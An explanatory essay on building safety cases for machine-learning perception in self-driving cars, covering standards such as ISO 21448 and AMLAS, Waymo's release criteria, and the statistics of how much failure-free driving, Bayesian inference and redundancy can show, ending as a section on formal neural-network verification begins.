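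The York view seems right about the structure of the safety argument. Hazard analysis, explicit claims and independent checks still apply, but the evidence for the claims is weaker because statistics and expert judgement have to replace some of what engineers used to learn from reading the code.

### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm from a car that works as designed, which ISO 26262 largely leaves out. Its central idea is the functional insufficiency, a shortfall in what the system was specified or able to do. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes the shortfall. For instance, a camera may be unable to distinguish a dark coat from a dark hedge when the sun is low. The camera has this insufficiency all day, but it causes harm only under the triggering condition, when low sun, coat and hedge occur together.

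The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. If a test drive reveals the low-sun problem, an unknown hazardous scenario becomes a known one. The developers can then add a radar, retrain the detector or exclude low sun from the operational design domain (ODD), and test again. They aim to make both hazardous groups small enough, though they can only estimate the size of the unknown group, usually from how often new problems turn up, whereas they can count the known one.

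To decide whether the risk is small enough, developers need an acceptance criterion and a validation target. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which describes Waymo's method, collects definitions in which the criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. The target is the value developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. For example, the criterion could be that pedestrian collisions are no more frequent than with careful human drivers, and the target could be a number of test miles without such a collision.

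ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence*, followed in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. It extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI components of road vehicles. It gives guidance on deriving safety requirements for these components, managing data, testing, building the assurance argument and monitoring the components in use, but it does not specify an acceptable detection rate.

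### One pedestrian detector through the six AMLAS stages

AMLAS, which was used in drafting ISO/PAS 8800, is the most detailed public method for building a safety case for one learned component. It assumes that developers train the component on labelled data before use and that it doesn't keep learning on the road. The method has six stages, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result. Many of its examples concern a camera-based detector for pedestrians at a crossing.

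In **scoping**, the developers start with a safety requirement for the whole car and work out the detector's share of it. In the example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. The same requirement would apply to a detector with no machine learning. The detector's share can be less demanding if a conventional component, such as a simple radar, provides a backup.

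**Safety requirements for the model.** The developers then translate the requirement into measurable properties of the network's output. The box that the network draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. The network must place the person within 5 pixels of the true position and identify whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Under the robustness requirements, it must meet these thresholds in all the lighting conditions of the ODD and for any pose.

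Translating a safety requirement into a figure such as 0.93 involves a lot of judgement. Suppose the network finds a pedestrian in 93% of video frames, and the car fails to react only if the network misses the person three times in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of this would be 0.07³, or about 1 in 2,900. But a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge looks much the same from one frame to the next, so the chance of three misses in a row could be close to 7 in 100. The developers also have to limit false alarms, because a detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would never miss anyone but would make the car unusable. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that experts review the requirements, or that developers simulate how a car behaves when its detector only just meets them.

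**Data.** The data need requirements of their own, which Hawkins and colleagues divide into four kinds:

- Relevance: the camera's position in the images must match its position on the car, which excludes aerial views.
- Completeness: the images must cover sunlight, cloud, street lighting and unlit country roads.
- Accuracy: labels must follow a precise convention, such as marking the part of each pedestrian closest to the road.
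- Balance: the images must contain enough of each group and condition that matters, such as wheelchair users or rain.

A complete set of data is impossible to collect in practice. For a road-sign reader, the guidance divides time of day into seven classes, weather into seven, and how much of the sign is hidden into eight. With 43 types of sign, that makes 16,856 combinations. A pedestrian detector with the same classes would start with 392 combinations, and adding ten poses and ten styles of clothing would raise that to 39,200. Some of the most important images are also impractical to collect, such as a young child running out in front of a fast car. Developers can simulate them, but must then justify the claim that the simulation is realistic enough.

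The guidance also considers training on JAAD, a public dataset. JAAD is carefully labelled and shows many poses but few types of crossing, so a developer who used it would have to explain why so few types are acceptable for the streets where the system will operate.

The developers train several candidate networks, test them on data held back from training, and choose one. They log each decision and its reason. If most errors occur in bright sunlight, for example, they collect more sunny images. Choosing a network can involve an uncomfortable trade-off, because one candidate might be better with adults in daylight and another with children at dusk, even though both satisfy every written requirement.

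**Verification.** A separate team now tries to make the chosen network fail on images that the developers have never seen. The team looks for difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden pedestrian in fog at night. The images must stay secret so that nobody can tune the network to them.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this stage with a road-sign detector in fog. Testers increase the level of artificial fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement, which happens at 0.5 on their scale. If the fog in normal operation stays below that level, they can argue that the detector is robust enough. To make the same argument for pedestrian detection, they would have to relate the artificial scale to real fog, for example by the distance at which a person disappears from view.

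**Deployment.** The developers install the network in the car and check that their assumptions about the camera, computer and software still hold. They also repeat the verification tests on the car's computer. After release, online monitoring checks the detector's performance as the car drives and can switch the car to a safer mode. Offline monitoring is used to detect changes in the world that make the requirements out of date. For example, if electric scooters become common after release, the detector could still meet its requirements but be inadequate.

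Researchers have tried AMLAS on real components. Paterson and colleagues report that Borg and colleagues, an independent team, used it for a pedestrian emergency braking system and found context and safety requirements particularly important, especially when combined with simulation. Hawkins, the lead author of the AMLAS guidance, and others produced a complete argument for a wildfire alert system. These cases show that people can carry out the method, but not that it makes components safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating its effectiveness, and they list open questions, including how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. The semantic gap lies in those steps. AMLAS doesn't close it, but requires developers to document how they dealt with it so that reviewers can challenge their reasoning.

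### The rest of the car and the street

AMLAS takes the requirement for the whole car as given. Somebody still has to show that 50 metres is the right distance, which depends more on the car and the road than on the detector. The car in the earlier stopping example needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, or about 35 on a wet road where it can brake only half as hard. From 80 km/h it needs about 46 metres, or about 82 on the wet road. A detector that works perfectly at 50 metres is therefore adequate in three of these cases, but at 80 km/h on the wet road the car would still hit the pedestrian.

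The SACE guidance, from the same York group, covers this wider argument. AMLAS then starts from the requirement that developers derive for the detector. The claim that the car remains safe outside its operating context needs separate evidence. If fog comes down halfway through a journey, the car can't just stop, because it may be on a level crossing or in a fast lane. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has to be combined with guidance such as SACE or ISO 21448, because safety is a property of the whole system.

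UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and requires developers to produce a safety case. Favarò and colleagues describe it as setting a minimum list of topics to consider and leaving developers free to choose the format of the case. Several parts of the standard suggest that developers state the limitations of their evidence. It does not prescribe a number of test miles or a pass mark.

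The long list of topics in UL 4600 can help developers notice things they would otherwise overlook. For example, a prompt to consider unusual road users and lighting may lead a developer to think of people in costumes or a failed street light for the first time. But a developer can discuss every topic and still reach wrong conclusions about some of them, so conformity with UL 4600 is better evidence of thoroughness than of safety.

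### Arguments against the system's safety, inside its safety case

A conventional safety case consists mainly of reasons to believe that a system is safe. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, gives equal attention to reasons for doubt, which they call defeaters. Developers using the method record each defeater and either answer it, change the system or the claim, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the principles of classical assurance to AI.

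Suppose the claim is that a detector finds pedestrians at dusk, and the evidence is a score of 99% on dusk images. One defeater is that all the images come from one city. Another is that the same software labelled both the training and the test images, so the test would count the detector as correct when it repeated the software's mistakes. The developers could answer the first by testing on images from elsewhere and the second by having people label a sample independently.

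Assurance 2.0 also asks how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. A simple measure is the ratio

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

where E is the evidence and C the claim. If a good detector would pass an easy test with probability 0.95 and a dangerous one with probability 0.80, the ratio is about 1.2, and a pass should hardly change anyone's mind. With a harder test that a good detector passes with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with 0.1, the ratio is 9. The probabilities are usually expert estimates, so the ratio is less exact than it looks, but it does expose impressive scores on easy tests.

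Waymo uses a simpler version of the same idea. Favarò and colleagues describe a safety case in the form of tables in ordinary language. In it, Waymo argues that each acceptance criterion is reasonable and that the company has credible evidence of meeting it. Each row has the context, the argument and a link to the evidence. Two more columns, which Waymo added to counter bias, state the argument's limitations and describe the alternatives Waymo rejected, with its reasons. Waymo has published this template and a summary of one example, but not the completed case, so outsiders can't judge whether the counter-arguments are serious.

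### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo has said more about how it decides to release new software. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What the reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazard analyses and the measures that follow from them |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible attacks are and what harm they could do |
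| Verification and validation | Requirements that have not passed their tests, and the resulting risk |
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
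| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios with high potential for injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, graded by the worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour |
| Field safety | New sources of harm in daily operation |

The collision avoidance test largely removes the need to specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo runs the candidate software in simulation, records collisions and serious injuries in each scenario, and compares the results with those of a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 50 scenarios and the model driver hits the pedestrian in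 10. Waymo's software might avoid five of those ten collisions but hit one pedestrian whom the model driver avoided. It would still score well on this group of scenarios overall, with six collisions to the model driver's ten.

The comparison has two weaknesses. An aggregate score can hide a collision with a pedestrian whom a human driver would have avoided, and the test includes only scenarios that somebody thought of or recorded. Other criteria partly make up for these weaknesses. The review of vulnerable road users examines notable events from all the other criteria. The high-severity review considers how often Waymo is still discovering new dangerous scenarios, as a rough guide to how many remain unknown.

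The people responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior leaders, which recommends a decision to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog, introducing the software in stages, or capping the number of miles. For example, if the board thought a release might cause a serious injury once in 5 million to 20 million miles, a cap of 1 million miles would limit the expected number of serious injuries to between 0.05 and 0.2. The cap limits the harm while the company finds out whether its prediction was right, but it doesn't make any single journey safer.

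Favarò and colleagues say that a full numerical total of the risks is not currently achievable, so the committee and the board weigh the twelve results qualitatively. No criterion has formal priority, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. Favarò and colleagues publish no targets and say that the criteria are not sufficient on their own. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo assesses, but not what results it accepts. Even so, Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that no company in the industry had previously published so much detail about its safety process, and that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness.

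### A partial safety case for SimLingo

A passenger can tell a car driven by a vision-language-action model to do something dangerous, a hazard that AMLAS's pedestrian detector doesn't have. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images and can follow instructions in words. If a passenger says "reverse" while someone is walking behind the car, the model should refuse.

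Yu and colleagues began with the kind of hazard analysis that ISO 26262 requires. They listed five functions of the system and nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, and asked what would happen in each situation if a function failed. Conventional hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so they added "safe events", in which the car carries out a harmless instruction. From the results they made two patterns, or reusable outlines of an argument. Developers can use one to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern divides its main claim into smaller claims about particular situations, which developers must support with evidence.

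The patterns make it easier to see what a developer would have to show, but they don't establish that SimLingo is safe on a road. Yu and colleagues present only part of the safety case, which applies to the CARLA simulator, where other vehicles and pedestrians move randomly. One reason they give for accepting safe instructions is that the system should reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points, which is a goal of the simulator's benchmark. They leave ambiguous and hostile instructions, contradictions between words and images, and the handling of uncertainty to future work.

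Yu and colleagues found that the safety of an instruction depends heavily on context, so somebody has to label instructions as safe or dangerous, and the semantic gap arises again in that labelling. "Overtake" is a safe instruction on an empty road and a dangerous one before a blind bend, but the cases in between are as hard to specify as the definition of a pedestrian. The safety case also still needs the older kind of argument. One of its goals is that SimLingo processes camera information properly, and supporting that claim alone would require all the work done on the pedestrian detector.

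### Rationalising a decision already made

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and they have a strong incentive to find it if the company has already decided to launch. Machine learning makes the problem worse because many steps depend on judgement. A team under pressure could choose a convenient test set, accuracy threshold or human benchmark, and defend each choice plausibly.

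This has happened with a conventional system. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the serious fire hazard. An independent adviser had signed off the work without checking it properly.

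Favarò and colleagues take Leveson's criticism seriously. Besides adding the two extra columns, Waymo has certified safety experts write the case, none of whom developed the methods they describe. The owners of the methods check the descriptions for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. But all of them work for Waymo. When the company published its approach in 2023, it was also already carrying passengers in Arizona and California while still developing the formal case. It defends this order on the grounds that the case documents procedures its staff really use, whereas an argument written first might describe procedures that exist only on paper. That is a fair point about accuracy, but it doesn't answer the worry about motive. Favarò and colleagues concede that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS".

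Independent review is a better answer if the reviewers can do more than read the safety case. The independent adviser on the Nimrod was of little use because it did not check the safety case properly. A reviewer of a pedestrian detector would need access to the data and the failed tests, the right to run new tests on images that the developers have not seen, and enough authority to delay a release. AMLAS already requires some separation between developers and testers, though it allows both to work for the same company. In 2021 Waymo proposed that regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases, which would leave the most important check to the company that wants to launch.

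## How much failure-free operation would prove safety: the statistics

Developers can drive an autonomous car and count its collisions even if they can't specify what a pedestrian looks like. Collecting this evidence doesn't require understanding how the neural network works, so it could make up for some of the missing design evidence. But it takes a lot of driving to collect enough, because serious collisions are rare even among human drivers.

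### Three times the target distance

Suppose a car has collisions at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre, each independent of the others. The number of collisions in d kilometres then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is

P(0) = e^(−λd)

Let A be the highest acceptable rate. A car that is only just unacceptable, with λ slightly above A, could still get through the test by luck. Testers who want 95% confidence choose d so that the chance of this is at most 5%:

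e^(−Ad) = 0.05, so d = −ln(0.05)/A ≈ 3/A

The car has to drive about three times the target mean distance between collisions (1/A) without a collision. If the target is one collision per 3.85 million km, the test takes about 11.5 million km.

ISO 21448, the standard on harm from cars that work as designed, contains the same formula but doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the standard's own example uses 67% confidence. The multiple is then about 1.1, compared with 3 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

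At a 95% confidence level, a car with an unacceptable collision rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Good cars also often fail the same test. A car with half the acceptable collision rate would pass only 22% of the time, and a car with a tenth of the acceptable rate would pass 74% of the time.

Testers can allow some collisions if they set the number beforehand. The required distance rises to 4.7/A with one permitted collision and 6.3/A with two. They can't plan for no collisions, have one, and then extend the test to 4.7/A, because a barely unacceptable car would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential tests let testers check the results as they come in. But Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, with a 1% limit on the chance of accepting a bad car, the best-known sequential test can finish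 sooner than the ordinary one only if testers tolerate rejecting a good car about 92% of the time or more.

### Deaths on American roads

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to human driving in 2016. Their benchmarks were the US rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, obtained these distances:

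| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

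A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange, the software engineer Derek Jones (2025) objects to the choice of a hundred cars, pointing out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. He is right that large fleets make the distances achievable. Waymo had passed 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026, although with many versions of its software. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before it sold cars to the public, and a fleet of 100,000 would already expose the public to the risk it is supposed to measure.

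*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) raises another objection, that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all calculated mileages with a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is valid, but it doesn't affect every figure. The 275 million miles don't depend on that distribution, and the 11 billion correspond to about 99 expected deaths, enough for the normal approximation to work well. The approximation is inaccurate for much safer cars. If a car's death rate were 80% below the human one, one of RAND's formulas would give only 78 million miles, less than the 275 million needed with no deaths.

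Testing safety claims about injuries and crashes takes much less driving than testing claims about deaths, so a company can gather good evidence about common crashes long before it has any about deaths. It can't assume that deaths will fall in proportion to crashes, because a driverless car might avoid most parking bumps and rear-end collisions but, very occasionally, fail to detect a pedestrian while travelling at full speed.

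Testing a learned detector by itself is even more expensive, because somebody has to label what is in each image. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated the cost for Germany, where people drive about 250 million km per road death. Their most favourable case uses one image every 10 metres, or 25 billion images per death. They multiply this by 3 for statistical confidence, by 10 because they assume the public will expect machines to be at least ten times safer, and by 2 because perception can account for only half the acceptable risk, which gives 1.5 trillion images. If each took five minutes to label at the minimum wage, the labels would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. They acknowledge that several of these factors are guesses. Automatic labelling would cost far less, but the developers would then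 need evidence that the labels were right.

### Aircraft software in 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, or a mean time between failures of about 10 billion hours. They calculated that testers would have to run one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, before they could expect to see a failure.

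They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from a program's improvement as programmers remove its faults. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how much a period of safe operation should change an engineer's beliefs. For an engineer who starts with a flat prior, treating every value of λ as equally plausible, a clean run of distance d gives λ the probability density d·e^(−λd). The probability of a second clean run of the same length is then

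∫ d·e^(−λd) · e^(−λd) dλ = 1/2

where the integral runs over all positive λ. A car that has driven 10 million km without a collision therefore has only an even chance of doing it again, unless the engineer has other reasons to trust it. In the exchange that Jones joined, Strigini recalled their aviation example. The flying that is possible before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence the engineers already claimed.

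The electronics standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its highest integrity level. The standard also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

The US road death rate is a less demanding target than the failure rate required of aircraft. At 25 mph, it is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, some 2,700 times the failure rate in Butler and Finelli's example. But aircraft engineers can also rely on tracing code to requirements, reviewing it and sometimes proving it correct. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), machine learning rules out most of these methods, which makes operational testing more important. A self-driving car therefore needs much less evidence in total than an airliner, but a larger share of it has to come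 from driving.

### Roads, weather and safety drivers

The formula assumes that the collision rate stays constant, which is only reasonable if the test driving resembles the driving that customers will do. The overall rate is an average over different conditions:

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + …

Here λ₁ is the collision rate in one condition and w₁ is the share of driving done in it. Suppose a car has 0.1 collisions per million km in dry weather and 3 in heavy rain. If 1% of the test driving is in heavy rain, the average is about 0.13, or one collision per 7.8 million km, which meets the target of one per 3.85 million. If customers do 10% of their driving in heavy rain, the same car's average rises to 0.39, or one per 2.6 million km, which doesn't meet the target.

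Engineers call the mix of situations in which people will use a system its operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that any estimate of a learned classifier's reliability has to include this profile explicitly. It is hard to know how often rare conditions occur, and the mix changes, for example when a company moves its cars to another city.

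Cars tested before release usually have a safety driver on board, which makes failures harder to count. If the driver or an automatic monitor brakes before the car reaches a pedestrian, analysts have to work out whether the car would have stopped without the intervention. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. Analysts usually use simulation to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on how they model the other road users.

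Strigini agrees that the assumption of constant conditions is normally wrong, but he defends doing the calculation anyway. If a company's mileage couldn't support its safety claim even under constant conditions, it can't support the claim on real roads, where conditions change.

### Retraining and earlier miles

Software updates are a more serious problem because, on a strict reading of the formula, the count of failure-free distance restarts with each release. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million km a month and the company releases a newly trained network every month. After a year, the fleet has driven 24 million km, more than twice the distance in the 11.5 million km example. But no version has driven more than 2 million km, and the version now on the road may have driven none.

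That seems too harsh, since the brakes, sensors and much of the software haven't changed. To keep some credit for the old miles, however, the developers have to make an assumption about the update. Say they think there is a 90% chance that the new network is as good as the old one, whose collision rate is low enough to ignore here, and a 10% chance that retraining has introduced a weakness that causes one collision per million km. After m million km without a collision, the probability that the network has the weakness is

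0.1e^(−m) / (0.1e^(−m) + 0.9)

This falls to 1% after 2.4 million km, which is much less testing than starting again would take. But the 90% has to come from evidence other than the mileage, such as regression tests (repeats of earlier tests on the new version) or the company's experience with previous updates. A milder weakness would take longer to find. If it caused one collision per 4 million km, the same reduction in doubt would take 9.6 million km.

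With conventional software, a programmer can sometimes show that a change to the parking function can't affect emergency braking, but retraining a shared network can alter its response to any input, so developers have little basis for such an argument. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly and make earlier results unrepresentative.

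Developers who repair a system after a collision may believe they have removed the cause and so leave the collision out of the new version's record. If they still count the old version's collision-free miles, the combined record will look better than the old version's did, even though nobody has yet shown that the new version is safer.

A history of steady improvement is useful evidence, but it has the weakness that Butler and Finelli found in extrapolating from repairs. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied how often human drivers took over from Waymo's cars during 51 months of public road testing, while the company kept updating the software. Takeovers are frequent enough to reveal a trend, but they are only loosely connected to deaths, because a driver may take over from a car that is blocking traffic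 as well as from one that has failed to detect a cyclist.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A company has some reason to think a car is safe before putting it on the road. Bayesian statistics can take this into account by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over possible collision rates, and updating it as the car drives.

When a test records no collisions, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior. The flat prior used above gives a multiple of about 3, the same as the ordinary test. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces the multiple to 1.9. Statisticians widely regard it as uninformative, yet choosing it would shorten the test by more than a third without any additional evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into a better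 one.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids having to specify a whole distribution. The assessors state only what their evidence supports, and the method then assumes the worst distribution that is consistent with it. For example, they might say that they are 90% confident that the car meets a strict engineering goal, ε, which is ten times better than the acceptable rate A. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal is only just unacceptable, since that kind of bad car is most likely to survive the test. If θ is the initial confidence, the confidence that the car is acceptable after a clean distance d is at least

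θe^(−εd) / (θe^(−εd) + (1 − θ)e^(−Ad))

With a target of one collision per 3.85 million km and an initial confidence of 90%, the car needs 3.2 million km without a collision to reach 95%. If the assessors start at 50%, it needs 12.6 million km, more than the ordinary test requires. At 10%, it needs 22 million km.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* likewise finds substantial advantages when the car's design gives strong grounds to expect safety before road testing. Strigini adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand. This is a problem for learned components, because an initial confidence of 90% would have to come from the kind of safety case described earlier, in which engineers often can't say why a network gives the right answer.

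Dong and colleagues try to supply part of that prior evidence. They estimate how likely a classifier is to make a mistake in small regions around possible inputs, and weight each region by how often it will come up in use. They have tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. It requires knowing the operational profile and the correct classifications, and gaps in that knowledge also make road testing hard to interpret.

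The records must also distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, brakes unnecessarily twice and fails to brake twice. A log that records only "four failures" could equally describe four cases of unnecessary braking or four failures to brake. They found that assessors who used such coarse records could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be conservative.

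Companies can also use this kind of inference to limit risk while they collect evidence. With the flat prior, a car that has driven 10 million km without a collision has a 91% chance of driving another 1 million km without one, but only a 50% chance of driving another 10 million. A company might therefore approve a short extension, look at the results and then approve a longer one. Bishop and colleagues, whose work Salako and Muhammad summarise, have developed a conservative version of this inference for staged releases. Waymo's practice of capping the mileage of a new release follows similar reasoning.

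### Encounters and near misses

Testers can learn faster from events that happen more often than collisions. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once every 5,000 km on average. To keep collisions of this type to one per 3.85 million km, the car must avoid the pedestrian in all but one of every 770 encounters. By the same rule of three, about 2,300 such encounters without a collision would be enough for 95% confidence, and testers can stage them.

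ISO 21448 permits this kind of decomposition. The testers also have to estimate how often pedestrians step out, which adds uncertainty, and show that the staged encounters are like the real ones. The method doesn't cover types of collision that nobody has thought of.

Extreme-value analysis estimates the collision rate from near misses. Analysts record how close each conflict came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones, and extend it to the point of impact. For instance, a fleet might record 1,000 conflicts per million km in which the time to collision fell below one second. If the curve is exponential with a scale of σ seconds, the share of these conflicts that end in a collision is e^(−1/σ). A scale of 0.10 seconds gives one collision per 22 million km, but a scale of 0.12 gives one per 4.2 million, so an error of 0.02 seconds in the fitted scale changes the estimate by a factor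 of about five.

A more basic objection is that failures of learned perception can differ in kind from most near misses, which happen when the car detects the other road user and brakes a little late. If the car doesn't detect a pedestrian at all, it may hit them at full speed, and a curve fitted to late braking may not predict how often that happens. Betschinske and colleagues rate extreme-value analysis well for giving a measurable reduction in test distance, but their rating on threats to its validity ranges from negative to positive.

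### Redundant channels and shared errors

Redundancy promises much larger savings. Suppose a car has three perception channels and acts on the majority, so it fails only when at least two are wrong at the same time. If each channel misses a pedestrian with probability p, and their errors are independent, the probability that the whole system misses is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

With p equal to 1 in 10,000, the system misses about 1 pedestrian in 33 million. To show this directly, testers would need about 100 million encounters without a miss. To show that each channel is good enough, they would need about 41,000 encounters per channel, including an allowance for making three separate claims. The total is 123,000 encounters, about 800 times fewer than the direct test requires.

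Now suppose that a share c of each channel's misses affects all three channels at once. Low sun might defeat every camera on the car, and networks trained on similar images might all miss a person in a costume. The probability of a system failure becomes roughly cp + 3p²:

| Share of misses that all three channels have in common | Pedestrians the system misses |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 33 million |
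| 1% | 1 in 970,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 |

Even a 1% overlap makes the system more than 30 times worse. With a 50% overlap, it is only twice as good as a single channel.

Gottschalk and colleagues derive a similar limit for a two-channel system that fails only if both channels are wrong. If the channels' errors are independent, redundancy cuts the number of images needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.01, redundancy can cut the number by a factor of at most about 100.

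They then measured the correlation between pairs of small networks on simple image tasks. For handwritten letters, it was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and about 0.58 when each learned from different images. For small photographs of animals and machines, using separate images lowered it from about 0.74 to 0.65. Using a different network design or different starting weights made hardly any difference. Special training could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing each network a three-dimensional object from a different direction helped more, though not enough to achieve the savings that independence would allow.

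These are toy tasks, and a radar and a camera differ more than two views of a handwritten digit do. But versions of conventional software also tend to fail together. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. People tend to go wrong on the same difficult parts of a problem, and networks apparently do too.

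Developers can't easily show by testing that redundant versions of a system fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Gottschalk and colleagues find that proving the correlation is low enough for the full reduction in testing takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Developers therefore have to argue for independence mainly from the design, for example by showing that low sun blinds a camera but not a radar. Betschinske and colleagues doubt that a fully independent channel is usually affordable or desirable even for emergency braking, so in most cases they expect redundancy to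 reduce testing only for smaller parts of a system.

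## Mathematical proof and independent monitors

Test driving covers only a sample of situations, and a learned component can fail in the ones that weren't tested. A mathematical proof can cover every input within stated limits. Researchers can now prove useful facts about some neural networks, but they can't prove that a camera system will detect every pedestrian. When engineers can't prove a network safe, they can add a simpler component that overrules its dangerous outputs.

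### How a tool proves something about a network

Anyone who wants a proof has to write down a region X of possible inputs and a condition Y on the output. The claim to prove is

f(x) satisfies Y for every x in X

where f is the network with its weights fixed. A verification tool searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, the claim is false and the engineers have a specific failure to study. If it can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the claim. It can also run out of time and settle nothing.

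The region usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, so the tool works from the network's structure. In many networks, each hidden node adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a toy network could have one input x, two hidden nodes that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. The claim to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

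Each node can reach 1, so a quick upper bound on the output is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The tool then splits the region at zero. When x is zero or more, the second node gives 0, and when x is negative, the first node gives 0. The output is therefore at most 1 in both cases, and together they cover the whole region, so the claim is true.

Larger networks have many more cases. Each ReLU node either passes its input on or outputs zero, so 300 nodes allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No known method is fast on every problem of this kind. Practical tools find bounds tight enough to rule out most of the combinations without examining them.

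### The ACAS Xu networks

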